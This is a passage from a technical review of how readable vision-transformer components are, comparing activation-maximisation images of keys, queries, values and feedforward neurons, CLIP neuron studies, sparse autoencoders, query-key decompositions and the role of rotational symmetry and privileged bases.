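If 40% of keys, queries and values could give readable images, a random sample of 18 would contain no readable image only about once in 10,000 tries. If the rate were 7%, this would happen about three times in ten. The published pictures from layers 1 and 11 are therefore too few to establish that expansion neurons do better there. The claim depends heavily on what Ghiasi and colleagues saw in images they did not publish. They may well be right, but to check, a reader would have to rerun their code on a random sample of each kind of unit.

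A score would make such a comparison less dependent on anyone's eye. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines one, the MonoSemanticity score, for how alike the images are that activate a unit. It is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

Here a_n is the unit's scaled activation on image n, and s_nm is the similarity of images n and m. The score lies between −1 and 1. A pair of images gets more weight when both activate the unit strongly.

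Suppose two photographs of gravel have a similarity of 0.9 and activate a neuron at 1.0 and 0.8. A photograph of a teapot has a similarity of 0.2 to the first and 0.1 to the second. If the teapot activates the neuron at 0.1, the score is 0.76. If it activates the neuron at 0.9, the score falls to 0.40, because the neuron responds strongly to two unrelated things.

Anyone could compute this score for the keys, queries, values and expansion neurons of ViT-B/16 on the same photographs, though the result would depend on the model used to judge similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes an alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs neither such a model nor concept labels. Either score could show whether a unit responds to one kind of thing, but it would take a separate test to show whether activation maximisation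 reveals what that thing is.

### The survey of 38 models

Ghiasi and colleagues also applied the method to other vision transformers. They list 38 trained models from seven families, and the appendix has pictures for 32 of them:

| Family | Main difference from the original design | Models listed | With pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | None | 2 | 2 |
| DeiT | Trained with less data, sometimes with a second network as teacher | 6 | 6 |
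| CoaT | Combines attention with convolution at several scales | 5 | 2 |
| ConViT | Some attention layers start out behaving like convolutions | 3 | 3 |
| PiT | Reduces the number of tokens with depth | 6 | 6 |
| Swin | Restricts attention to small windows | 10 | 7 |
| Twins | Uses cheaper forms of attention across the image | 6 | 6 |

The models without pictures are three of the five CoaT models, the smallest Swin model, and two 384 × 384 pixel Swin models trained on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset. Ghiasi and colleagues don't explain why they left these out. The count of six for DeiT is right only if one label is wrong. Two sets of pictures have the same label, and one of them presumably belongs to a model that otherwise has none. The appendix also shows two CLIP models that are not on the list.

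Apart from the ViT and CLIP models, each model has between 7 and 28 neurons on display, none numbered above 19. Most come from the deeper half of the network. The pictures show that each of the 32 models has at least a few expansion neurons whose images Ghiasi and colleagues found presentable. This is evidence that the method does not depend on the details of ViT-B/16. Swin computes attention within local windows and CoaT uses convolutions, yet the feedforward layers of both also produced such images.

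The contrast between the feedforward layers and the keys, queries and values comes from ViT-B/16 alone. Ghiasi and colleagues published no visualisations of keys, queries or values from the other models in their survey. They visualise the output of the GELU unless they state otherwise, so the pictures of those models show expansion neurons.

The tiny version of DeiT, one of the smaller models, is relevant to Ghiasi and colleagues' width-based explanation. It has 192 numbers per token in its residual stream and 768 expansion neurons per block. They show visualisations of 14 of these neurons, so a layer of 768 numbers can produce images that they considered successful.

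### What training on captions changes

Captions describe viewpoints, quantities and moods as well as objects, so a CLIP model has to detect such features to match images with captions. Ghiasi and colleagues found expansion neurons in CLIP vision transformers that seem to respond to them.

For one neuron, the optimised image and the top photographs all show scenes from an elevated viewpoint, and the paper suggests that the neuron detects "from above". Another neuron, in layer 5, has an optimised image with sharp internal boundaries. Its top two photographs, one of an airport and one of an iPod being taken apart, each consist of distinct pictures placed side by side. The paper proposes that this neuron responds to captions like "before and after" or "step-by-step". The neuron for repetition, whose optimised image shows a crowd, belongs to the same group.

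Two neurons in layer 10 seem to represent whole categories. The optimised image for one resembles skulls next to tombstones, and the photographs that activate it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Ghiasi and colleagues interpret it as a morbidity neuron. The optimised image for the other contains a disco ball, and its top photographs show boomboxes, speakers, a record player, recording equipment and a performer. They interpret it as a music neuron.

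For these neurons, the optimised image is less informative on its own. Someone who saw only the disco ball would guess that the neuron detects disco balls, or perhaps shiny spheres. The label "music" comes from the photographs, which look very different from one another. For both neurons, Ghiasi and colleagues show seven of the ten photographs that activate it most and do not describe the other three. If those three had nothing to do with music, the label would be less convincing.

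They also report that several of these features do not occur in vision transformers trained only as classifiers. That is hard to establish from a few dozen neurons per layer, since a classifier could easily have a neuron for music among the remaining three thousand. CLIP models are also trained on different images than ImageNet classifiers, so any difference in their features could come from the images as well as the captions.

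### How many meanings does a CLIP neuron have?

Labels like "music" and "morbidity" suggest that a neuron has one meaning. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) examined this more systematically in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, mostly in a ViT-B/32 CLIP model. They also studied expansion neurons, but measured what each neuron contributes to the network's output instead of searching for inputs that excite it.

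A neuron can affect the output by several routes. It adds something to the residual stream of its own token, and if that is the CLS token, part of this goes straight to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues describe this direct effect as negligible. One could also switch the neuron off and see what changes, but other neurons often make up for the loss. They therefore isolated a third route, in which later attention heads copy the neuron's contribution from the image tokens to the CLS token. They call this the second-order effect:

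effect = Σ (p_i × a_i) × v

The sum runs over all tokens i and all heads in later layers. p_i is the neuron's activation at token i, and a_i is the weight the head gives this token when it updates the CLS token. The vector v is the direction in which the head passes the neuron's contribution to the output. It depends on the neuron and the head and, apart from normalisation, is the same for every image.

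To see which of these second-order effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their average over about 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the model's classification accuracy. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Replacing the effects of all neurons in layer 9 reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages, which also lets later layers compensate, left accuracy at 52.3%.

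They then found that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing that effect with its average on all other images barely reduced accuracy, but doing so on the 100 images with the largest effects caused a clear drop. The visualisations had also suggested that expansion neurons are selective. But a selective neuron can still have several meanings. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, so 2% of it could include every photograph from 20 classes.

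CLIP represents images and texts in the same space, and Gandelsman and colleagues used this to find out what a neuron contributes. They approximated each neuron's effect by a single direction in this space. In layer 9, this direction accounts for 48.2% of the variation in the effect, and replacing the full effects with the approximation barely changed accuracy. They then searched a large pool of texts for a small set whose representations add up to roughly that direction. One pool held the 30,000 most common English words, and another held about 28,000 image descriptions written by a language model.

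The results for four neurons in layer 9 include these top entries:

| Neuron | From the common words | From the image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes, a person in extreme weather |
| 600 | tents, svalbard, miles | a wiry weather-resistant coat, a lightweight sleeping bag, a Border Terrier jumping |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | a lime garnish, candies in glass containers |
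| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine, a suit with pinstripes, a Bullmastiff's neck folds |

Neuron 4 is close to having one meaning, winter weather, but neuron 600 combines camping with a breed of dog. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that single neurons correspond to several, often unrelated concepts, citing the yacht and the cabriolet in neuron 2914.

That example is open to interpretation. A yacht, a cabriolet, a limousine and a pinstriped suit could all belong to a neuron for luxury, much as a disco ball and a boombox belong to one for music, but the neck folds of a Bullmastiff fit less well. Without a rule for when different things count as one concept, the same neuron can seem to support either view. The number of texts in a description doesn't show how many concepts the neuron represents, because Gandelsman and colleagues fixed that number in advance.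 They used up to 128 texts per neuron and needed about that many to approach the model's original accuracy.

Looking at more photographs can also reveal more of the concepts a neuron responds to. Gandelsman and colleagues found more concepts among the 50 images with the largest effects for a neuron than among the top 10. The appendix to Ghiasi and colleagues' paper has one validation photograph for each neuron of ViT-B/16, and one validation and one training photograph for each neuron of the CLIP models. Two photographs can confirm that a neuron responds to the thing in its optimised image, but they would usually not reveal a second meaning.

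The extra meanings affect what the model does. For pairs of classes, such as dog and deer, Gandelsman and colleagues picked the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that most influence the choice between the two. They collected words that these neurons link to the wrong class and had a language model combine them into descriptions of scenes. An image generator then produced pictures from these descriptions, such as a dog surrounded by objects that the neurons link to deer. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 of these dogs as deer over three runs, compared with 0.3 when the words came from 100 random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, CLIP misclassified 5.3 to 8.0 out of 100 pictures, compared with 0 to 1.3 with random neurons.

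Most of these success rates are low, and they come from 100 neurons acting together, so they don't show how many meanings any one neuron has. Gandelsman and colleagues did not examine the particular neurons that Ghiasi and colleagues labelled "music" and "morbidity", which might have fewer meanings than most. A simple way to check would be to look at the top 50 photographs for each of those two neurons.

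## Can keys, queries and the residual stream be read in some other way?

Ghiasi and colleagues made each of their published images of a key, query or value from one coordinate, using one optimisation procedure. When such an image is unreadable, the procedure may have been unsuitable, or the coordinate may mix several features. The component could also hold nothing a person would recognise, but results from other ways of reading keys, queries and the residual stream make that unlikely.

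### Other images of single coordinates

Zhu and Cangelosi made images for single coordinates of ViT-B/16's hidden states, which are most likely the residual stream after each block. They searched over Fourier waves instead of pixels, starting from random waves and taking 1,000 steps of gradient ascent. Before each step, they randomly transformed the image, for example by shifting, rotating or rescaling it. Their published images cover layers 1 to 5. In layers 1 and 2, they saw dots, lines and stripes that resemble woven fabric. Layers 3 and 4 have more structured groupings, and layer 5 has complex patterns that extend across the image.

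Ghiasi and colleagues had also found residual-stream coordinates roughly meaningful in the early layers, so the results agree where they overlap. Their 2022 images got worse in the deeper layers. Zhu and Cangelosi show no images from those layers, but they write that larger models tend to be harder to visualise in a way people can understand, particularly in deeper layers.

Even for the early layers, whether the images count as readable depends on who describes them. Zhu and Cangelosi call the patterns in layers 1 and 2 "fine-grained, high-frequency textures" and treat them as features, while Ghiasi and colleagues described their images of keys, queries and values in much the same terms but considered them failures. Zhu and Cangelosi don't score readability or compare their images with photographs that activate the same coordinates. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether a coordinate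 detects stripes or the search found an adversarial pattern.

Searching over waves may also do less to suppress fine noise than Zhu and Cangelosi suggest when they call the effect inherent. Converting waves to pixels is, apart from a constant factor, a rotation of the space of images. Plain gradient ascent takes the same path however the axes are rotated, so with a suitable step size it produces the same image from waves as from pixels. Olah and colleagues rescale the waves to hold back fine ones, but the algorithm Zhu and Cangelosi print lacks this step. If Zhu and Cangelosi's code matches their printed algorithm, only the random transformations hold back fine patterns.

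Benjamin Badger's web page *Transformer and Mixer Features* has images from ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16. His method effectively maximises the chosen activations by pushing them towards a large constant. After every step he blurs the image slightly and shifts it at random. Unlike the "Gaussian smoothing" of Ghiasi and colleagues, this is a real blur that directly weakens fine patterns. The formula for averaging over noise, exp(−2π²s²/P²), also holds for a blur, where s is the blur's standard deviation and P is the wavelength, both in pixels. With s = 0.5, stripes one pixel wide would keep 29% of their strength at each step, while a wave 32 pixels long would keep 99.5%. The lack of fine noise in his images is therefore partly due to the blur.

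Badger reports that the patterns become more abstract and complex with depth. He also made images for a neuron at a single patch, and their detail mostly appears in the region of that patch. This is further evidence that a vision transformer's activation at a patch usually depends on what is there.

Badger's page describes the units both as outputs of the feedforward layer and as outputs of the block. These differ, because the block's output also contains everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream. Ghiasi and colleagues published no images of the feedforward output, so if Badger used that output, his images add to their results without contradicting them. Some of his images also maximise several coordinates together, which amounts to visualising a combination of them. Like Zhu and Cangelosi, he gives no readability score.

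Both sources show that visualising individual coordinates of a 768-number vector can produce structured images, at least in the early layers. This is consistent with Ghiasi and colleagues, who claimed only that expansion neurons are easier to interpret, not that nothing else can be visualised. Neither source includes keys, queries or values.

### Paired directions in queries and keys

A query affects the network only through its dot products with keys, so it makes sense to study the two together. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, do this by analysing the weights. Let x_i and x_j be the vectors of two tokens as they enter an attention head, and W_q and W_k the matrices that turn them into a query and a key. Leaving out constant bias terms, the score that determines how much token i attends to token j is

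score = (W_q x_i) · (W_k x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_qᵀ W_k) x_j

In ViT-B/16 the combined matrix W_qᵀ W_k has 768 rows and 768 columns. A singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts, which gives

score = Σ_n (x_i · u_n) σ_n (v_n · x_j)

Each part, or mode, has a query direction u_n, a key direction v_n and a strength σ_n. The query directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the key directions. *SVD-Attention* (2026) explains that a head cannot have more modes than the width of its queries and keys, so a head in ViT-B/16 has at most 64 modes, and the whole model has at most 9,216.

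Suppose a mode has a strength of 5, token i measures 2 along its query direction, and token j measures 3 along its key direction. The mode then adds 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 to the score, or 3.75 after the division by 8. This gives token j about 43 times the attention weight of an otherwise identical token that measures 0. Measurements of −2 and −3 would give the same result. Each mode therefore links the positive ends of its query and key directions, and also their negative ends, and Pan and colleagues treat both pairs as features.

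These directions are better candidates for features than the coordinates of a query or key, because one can rewrite the coordinates without changing any score, and doing so leaves the modes the same. The modes can also be read from the queries and keys themselves. The measurement x_i · u_n is a fixed weighted sum of the query's 64 numbers, so whatever the mode responds to is present in the query even if it can't be read from any single number.

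Pan and colleagues looked for what each mode links by searching the ImageNet validation set for photographs in which one patch scores high along the mode's query direction and another scores high along its key direction. They coloured the patches red for the query direction and cyan for the key direction. Many modes had recognisable content. Some linked related objects or parts of one object, and others an object and its background.

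Pan and colleagues also compared the two directions within each mode. If the directions are similar, tokens attend to tokens like themselves. The average similarity, weighted towards strong modes, is high in the early layers and falls with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. They also tested 16 models from six families on 2,001 photographs, each with one odd object among a group of similar ones. Consistent with the first result, early layers in most models attended mainly to the same kind of object, and deeper layers attended more to other objects and the background. Some models trained without labels attended more to similar tokens again in their last layers.

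In the deeper layers, a key direction often matters because of the different query direction it is paired with. An image optimised for one coordinate of a key leaves out the query, so even a clear image would show only one side of the interaction.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) take the decomposition further in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, splitting each token's vector into a part due to its position and a part due to the picture. For each layer, they compute the average vector over all images and patches, and the average at each position. The position part is the position's average minus the overall average. The content part is the token's vector minus its position's average. If a coordinate averages 0.2 overall and 0.7 in the top-left patch, and is 1.5 there in one photograph, the position part is 0.5 and the content part is 0.8.

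They applied this to 5,000 ImageNet photographs in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. As a check, they trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's location. In the early layers, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on the full vectors but no better than chance on the content part.

In DINOv2, some modes link one kind of content to another, such as an ear to a snout or an eye to a head. Others link a position to a kind of content, such as the centre of the image to hands, and some link only positions, such as the top to the bottom. In both models, most of the strength of attention comes from modes that involve content.

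The position part adds the same amount to the sum over patches for every image, so activation maximisation is nearly insensitive to it and can raise only the content part. If a direction mostly encodes "left side of the image", the search would amplify whatever small response to content remains, and the result could look meaningless even though the direction has a simple meaning.

*Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021), by Amir and colleagues, reports that in the middle layers of one model, keys and queries depend more on position than values do. This may explain some of the failed images of keys and queries, but probably not all of them, because content plays a larger part in attention than position does, and the images of values failed as well.

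A mode that is strong in the weights may rarely be active, because real photographs may rarely contain tokens with high values along both of its directions. *SVD-Attention* examines whether real data leaves some modes unused. The decomposition also requires the directions within a head to be perpendicular, while features in superposition are only nearly perpendicular, so a mode can still mix several features.

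Activation maximisation could also target the projections x · u_n and x · v_n. Running Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure on both modes and single coordinates from the same heads would show whether the choice of coordinates caused the failures.

### Whole keys as descriptions of patches

Another method is to compare whole keys instead of reading individual directions. If patches that show similar things have similar keys, the keys contain information about those things, however it is spread across the individual numbers.

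Amir and colleagues tested this mainly on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They took the last-layer keys for 50 photographs of animals from five categories and projected them onto a plane so that similar keys landed close together. The DINO keys grouped mostly by body part, across different kinds of animal, while keys from a supervised vision transformer of the same design grouped mostly by class.

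They then used the vectors for two practical tasks. In co-segmentation, the aim is to outline the objects that a set of images has in common. They clustered the vectors of all patches in a set, kept the clusters that DINO's attention marked as important in most of the images, and refined the outlines. Each of the 40 sets had six images of related objects, such as a car, a bus and a train. The second task was to take a marked point on one object, such as an animal's ear, and find the matching point in another photograph. A match counted as correct if it fell within 10% of the image's longer side. They repeated both tasks with different vectors from DINO:

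| Vectors compared | Overlap with the true outlines | Points matched, layer 9 | Points matched, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 79.5% | 52.3% | 47.1% |
| Queries | 72.7% | 49.4% | 42.6% |
| Residual stream | 69.2% | 50.1% | 46.1% |
| Values | 49.2% | 44.0% | 41.6% |

Keys did best in every column, and values did worst. Even values matched about twice as many points as an older method based on a convolutional network, which reached 21.0%, so all four kinds of vector carry a good deal of information about what each patch shows.

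These scores come from DINO, while the failed images came from ViT-B/16. The result for parts may not carry over to ViT-B/16, because keys in the supervised model grouped by class instead of by part. Class is still recognisable content, so it is hard to argue that keys in a supervised model hold nothing readable.

CLIP provides evidence from a third kind of training. *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (2024) uses CLIP to label each region of an image with a text category, without further training. Among other changes, the method computes attention from the similarity between keys instead of between queries and keys, so patches with similar keys exchange information. This change alone improved the segmentation considerably, which suggests that similar keys in CLIP tend to mark patches of the same thing.

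Keys also record the layout of a scene. *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer* (Tumanyan et al., 2022) compares every key in an image with every other key, which gives a 196 × 196 table of similarities for an image of 196 patches. In DINO, the main patterns in this table follow objects and their parts but leave out surface appearance, such as a zebra's stripes. The method uses the table to preserve a scene's structure while giving it the appearance of another image.

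Keys hold information about appearance. According to *Neural Congealing* (2023), Tumanyan and colleagues also inverted keys, meaning that they reconstructed an image from the keys of a real photograph, and this showed how much of the photograph's detail the keys preserve. A synthetic image made from keys can therefore be informative, provided it uses the whole vectors. But inversion doesn't identify which directions in the key stand for which features, which is what activation maximisation is meant to find.

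### Learned directions in the residual stream

For the residual stream, sparse autoencoders offer a way to find such directions. Kim and colleagues published the broadest study of this kind, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They trained SAEs on the residual stream at different depths of a supervised ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and CLIP. Their SAEs keep only the k largest entries when they rewrite a token's vector x:

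z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the residual stream. Kim and colleagues chose settings that left less than 15% of the variation in x unexplained.

They then annotated 200 features per layer by hand, for a total of 6,600 across 11 layers in each of three models. Their labels run from layer 0 to layer 10, so "all layers" seems to leave out one of the twelve blocks. Not all of the 6,600 features were readable, and the annotation categories include "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable".

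In ViT-B/16, early features mostly respond to simple properties such as colours and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts. One feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals. Besides looking at examples, Kim and colleagues tested the curve detectors in the second layer on artificial images of curves at many angles. Each detector responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range.

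Two other kinds of feature would be difficult for activation maximisation. Some features respond to a fixed row, column or patch whatever the image shows, so changing the image cannot increase their response. Another feature, in layer 0, responds to L-shaped corners only when they line up with the patch grid. Jitter makes it harder to get a clean image of this feature, because it can shift a corner so that it falls across several patches. The search might instead fill the image with corners at many offsets, so that some line up after any shift.

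For each feature, Kim and colleagues showed raters the photographs that activated it most, the individual patches with the strongest activation, and related class labels. The patches were especially helpful in early layers, where a feature may respond to one small patch of a photograph. The team decided against synthetic images because earlier research had found them less effective than real examples and harder to interpret in vision transformers. Their results therefore show that these directions are readable through photographs, but not whether they would be readable through activation maximisation.

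The features also help explain what the model does. Kim and colleagues built circuits, small sets of connected units chosen for their influence on a prediction. In one example, ViT-B/16 recognises a Granny Smith apple through features for green in layers 0 to 5, a round shape in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8, and Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9.

To test such circuits, they replaced the activations of all units outside the circuit with their median values and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They call this share faithfulness and average it over circuits of different sizes. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, average faithfulness was 94.1% for SAE features in ViT-B/16 and 61.4% for raw neurons. The corresponding figures were 85.1% and 42.8% for DINOv2, and 82.3% and 32.4% for CLIP. Part of the faithfulness of feature circuits may not come from readable features, because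 these circuits can also include an error term, which contains whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct and has no interpretation of its own.

A test on misleading features is easier to interpret. Photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and ViT-B/16 relied on it to recognise them. Kim and colleagues switched off one misleading feature for each of seven classes. The model became better at separating real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature, with its score rising from 0.854 to 0.904. Its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. In these cases, the human interpretation of a feature was good enough to predict the effect of removing it.

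Kim and colleagues also compared features with raw neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 visualisations at random from both kinds of unit. Raters judged whether each one was interpretable without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron, answering yes (1 point), maybe (0.5) or no (0). The team rated them first, followed by 16 students with no specialist knowledge, who spent about two hours each. Both groups rated the features significantly higher than the neurons in every layer, though the paper gives the average scores only in a graph. Interpretability was generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle, where features often stood for abstract things, such as the space between two objects.

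The paper does not specify which neurons it used as the baseline. They were most likely single coordinates of the residual stream, because those are the numbers that the SAEs take as input and reconstruct. If so, the paper compares two ways of reading the same 768 numbers, and does not show whether SAE features are easier to read than the expansion neurons of the feedforward layers.

On this reading, the test also supports part of what Ghiasi and colleagues reported. Raters found single coordinates of the residual stream harder to interpret than SAE features even when they saw real photographs, so poor optimisation can't explain the difficulty. No one has tested keys, queries and values this way. One could show raters the top photographs for single key coordinates, mixed with those for the key directions that Pan and colleagues found, and ask the same question about each.

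## Why would feedforward neurons be easier to read one at a time?

Keys, queries and the residual stream hold plenty of recognisable content, but their single coordinates rarely show it, whereas single expansion neurons often do. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to width, since each patch has 3,072 expansion neurons but only 768 numbers in each of the other places they visualised. Another possible cause is the GELU, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Coordinates that the network's computation singles out in this way form a privileged basis. No such function acts on keys, queries and values.

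### Too many features for 768 numbers

If Ghiasi and colleagues are right, the parts of the model that are only 768 numbers wide are in superposition, with more than 768 features sharing those numbers, while the feedforward layer is wide enough to keep features relatively separate. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a hypothetical example of a language model with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. With 200 neurons, each of the 200 features could have its own.

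Extra neurons don't add information, though, because the 3,072 numbers that enter the GELU are fixed combinations of the token's 768. A wider layer lets the network pick out more directions, and the GELU can then remove some of the interference between features, because it shrinks small responses more than large ones. A response of 0.2 becomes 0.12, while a response of 3 stays almost exactly 3. The width explanation therefore relies partly on the GELU.

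Ghiasi and colleagues compare the crowded coordinates to the multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues described in 2021, but the comparison is loose. Goh's best-known examples respond to one subject in several forms, such as a photograph, a drawing and a written name, whereas a crowded coordinate responds to unrelated things. The closest match to Goh's neurons in Ghiasi and colleagues' paper is the pair of CLIP neurons for music and morbidity, but those are expansion neurons, which they count among the successes.

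They also claim that the crowding gets worse with depth, because early layers have fewer features to store. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give a reason to expect this in the residual stream. Every feedforward layer adds its results to the same few coordinates, and they expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. In ViT-B/16, 3,072 expansion neurons have written to the stream by the start of the second block, or four per coordinate, and 33,792 by the start of the last block, or 44 per coordinate. Neurons are not the same as features, so these ratios only indicate how the crowding grows. Among the published failures, only the pictures of the residual stream get worse with depth.

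It is also unclear whether to count a key's width as 768 or 64. Each head works with its own 64 numbers, so a key may be far more crowded than if it had 768. But a single head may need only a small part of what the token contains.

### Rotating queries and keys

Suppose we rotate all the queries and keys in one head by the same rotation R. In 64 dimensions, this means replacing the coordinates with 64 new ones, each a mixture of the old, without changing any lengths or angles. The attention score stays the same:

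(Rq) · (Rk) = qᵀRᵀRk = qᵀk = q · k

The middle step works because RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation R. To build the rotated network, we replace the weight matrices W_q and W_k with RW_q and RW_k and rotate any bias terms too. The softmax receives the same scores as before, so every later number in the network is unchanged.

Values can be rotated too, as long as the output matrix W_o rotates them back. If a_j is the attention weight on token j, the head's contribution to the residual stream is

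(W_oRᵀ) Σ_j a_j (Rv_j) = W_o Σ_j a_j v_j

Rotating a head's value vectors rotates their weighted sum in the same way, because each attention weight multiplies a whole vector. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) describes two independent rotational symmetries in each head, one for queries and keys and another for values and outputs. A rotation of 64 coordinates has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 adjustable angles, so each head in ViT-B/16 has 2,016 for its queries and keys and another 2,016 for its values.

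The freedom extends beyond rotations. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, or do the same with the values and the output matrix. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving it in every key leaves the attention scores unchanged, so even the relative sizes of the coordinates are arbitrary.

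Two networks can thus give identical predictions for every image even though coordinate 0 of a key is a different mixture of features in each. An image optimised for that coordinate depends partly on which of these equivalent networks training happened to produce. If a feature points in a random direction among a head's 64 coordinates, each coordinate typically receives about 1/√64, or an eighth, of its strength. Each coordinate also receives similar shares of all the other features, so the optimised image may have no recognisable subject even if the head has far fewer features than coordinates.

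### Why the GELU prevents this

The feedforward layer has a nonlinear step between its two linear maps, and rotating a vector before that step generally gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. The example below rotates a two-dimensional vector k by 45°, first treating k as a key and then as the input to a GELU.

| | Original | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| q | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) |
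| k | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.141, 0.990) |
| q · k | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GELU applied to k | (0.631, 0.435) | (0.079, 0.830) |
| The same, turned back by 45° | – | (0.643, 0.532) |

The dot product survives the rotation. The GELU's output does not, and turning it back by 45° doesn't restore the original.

No other matrix can restore the original outputs for all inputs either. For example, without a rotation, the GELU turns the opposite inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (0.84, 0) and (−0.16, 0). With the rotation, it gives (0.54, 0.54) and (−0.17, −0.17). A matrix that restores the first output must send (1, 1) to (1.57, 0), but one that restores the second must send it to (0.94, 0), so no single matrix can restore both.

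According to *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), a feedforward layer applies a function to each number separately, so the only changes that preserve its output are permutations, which reorder the neurons. Attention has no such function between its paired matrices, so it allows rotations. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out the permitted changes for several functions. The ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, allows positive rescaling of each neuron as well as reordering. In all these cases, each neuron stays the same except for its order or scale.

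A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons. If a neuron carries a single feature, the GELU can suppress weak signs of that feature without affecting anything else, but if it carries two, the GELU acts on their sum. Elhage and colleagues stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this alignment is not guaranteed, because superposition works against it. They add that asking whether a single coordinate is interpretable only makes sense in a privileged basis.

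Even among feedforward neurons, some are easier to read than others. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that neurons whose activity rises and falls with that of the rest of the population tend to be less interpretable.

The width explanation also depends on this alignment. Even if a layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, something must align the features with single neurons, and the GELU is the obvious candidate.

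### Limits on the freedom to rotate

Some transformers use rotary position encoding, which turns pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to make language models easier to compress, shows that this leaves only a separate rotation within each pair. A head with 64 coordinates then has 32 free angles for its queries and keys instead of 2,016, while its values can still rotate freely. ViT-B/16 doesn't have this restriction because it adds learned position vectors at the start instead.

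Other models normalise queries and keys and then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. With factors of 2 and 1, the key (0.8, 0.6) becomes (1.6, 0.6), which has length 1.71. The rotated key (0.141, 0.990) becomes (0.283, 0.990), which has length 1.03. Rotations preserve length, so the two results are no longer rotations of each other. A single factor for all coordinates would still allow queries and keys to be rotated freely. The attention layers of ViT-B/16 have no such factors for queries and keys.

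Training can also favour certain coordinates even when the network's function doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In theory, one can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the network's output by also rotating every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the stream of a 200-million-parameter language model was partly aligned with its coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values.

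The alignment between features and coordinates was measured with kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when extreme values are common. If features pointed in random directions, a token's coordinates should look roughly normal. The actual coordinates were far from normal, but after a random rotation their kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

Layer normalisation was a plausible cause of the extreme values because it treats coordinates individually. The team trained a model with a version that works identically in any rotated basis, and the extreme values remained. Rounding errors were another possible cause, but rotating the trained model barely changed its performance. The team then trained a model that rotated the vectors whenever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. It learned just as well, and the extreme values appeared in the coordinates used inside the layers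 instead of those of the stream.

They tentatively attribute this to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each weight's update separately and therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. A follow-up post on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this. Its 12-million-parameter language model showed no such alignment when trained with SGD, a simpler optimiser without these separate adjustments.

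Adam could affect the coordinates of queries and keys in the same way, so they may be less arbitrary than the algebra allows. But these experiments measured only extreme values, and a coordinate with extreme values may not correspond to a readable feature. They also used language models, and a vision transformer might behave differently.

### Evidence from convolutional networks

The clearest test of the basis explanation predates vision transformers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well single units match visual concepts that people had labelled in photographs. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with the regions labelled for each of 1,197 concepts. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. A layer's score was the number of different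 concepts with at least one detector.

They applied this to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which has 256 channels after a ReLU. Then they randomly rotated those channels and counted again. The number of concepts fell by 80%, although the layer still had 256 numbers at each position and the same information. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This contradicted an earlier claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random combinations of units are as interpretable as the units themselves.

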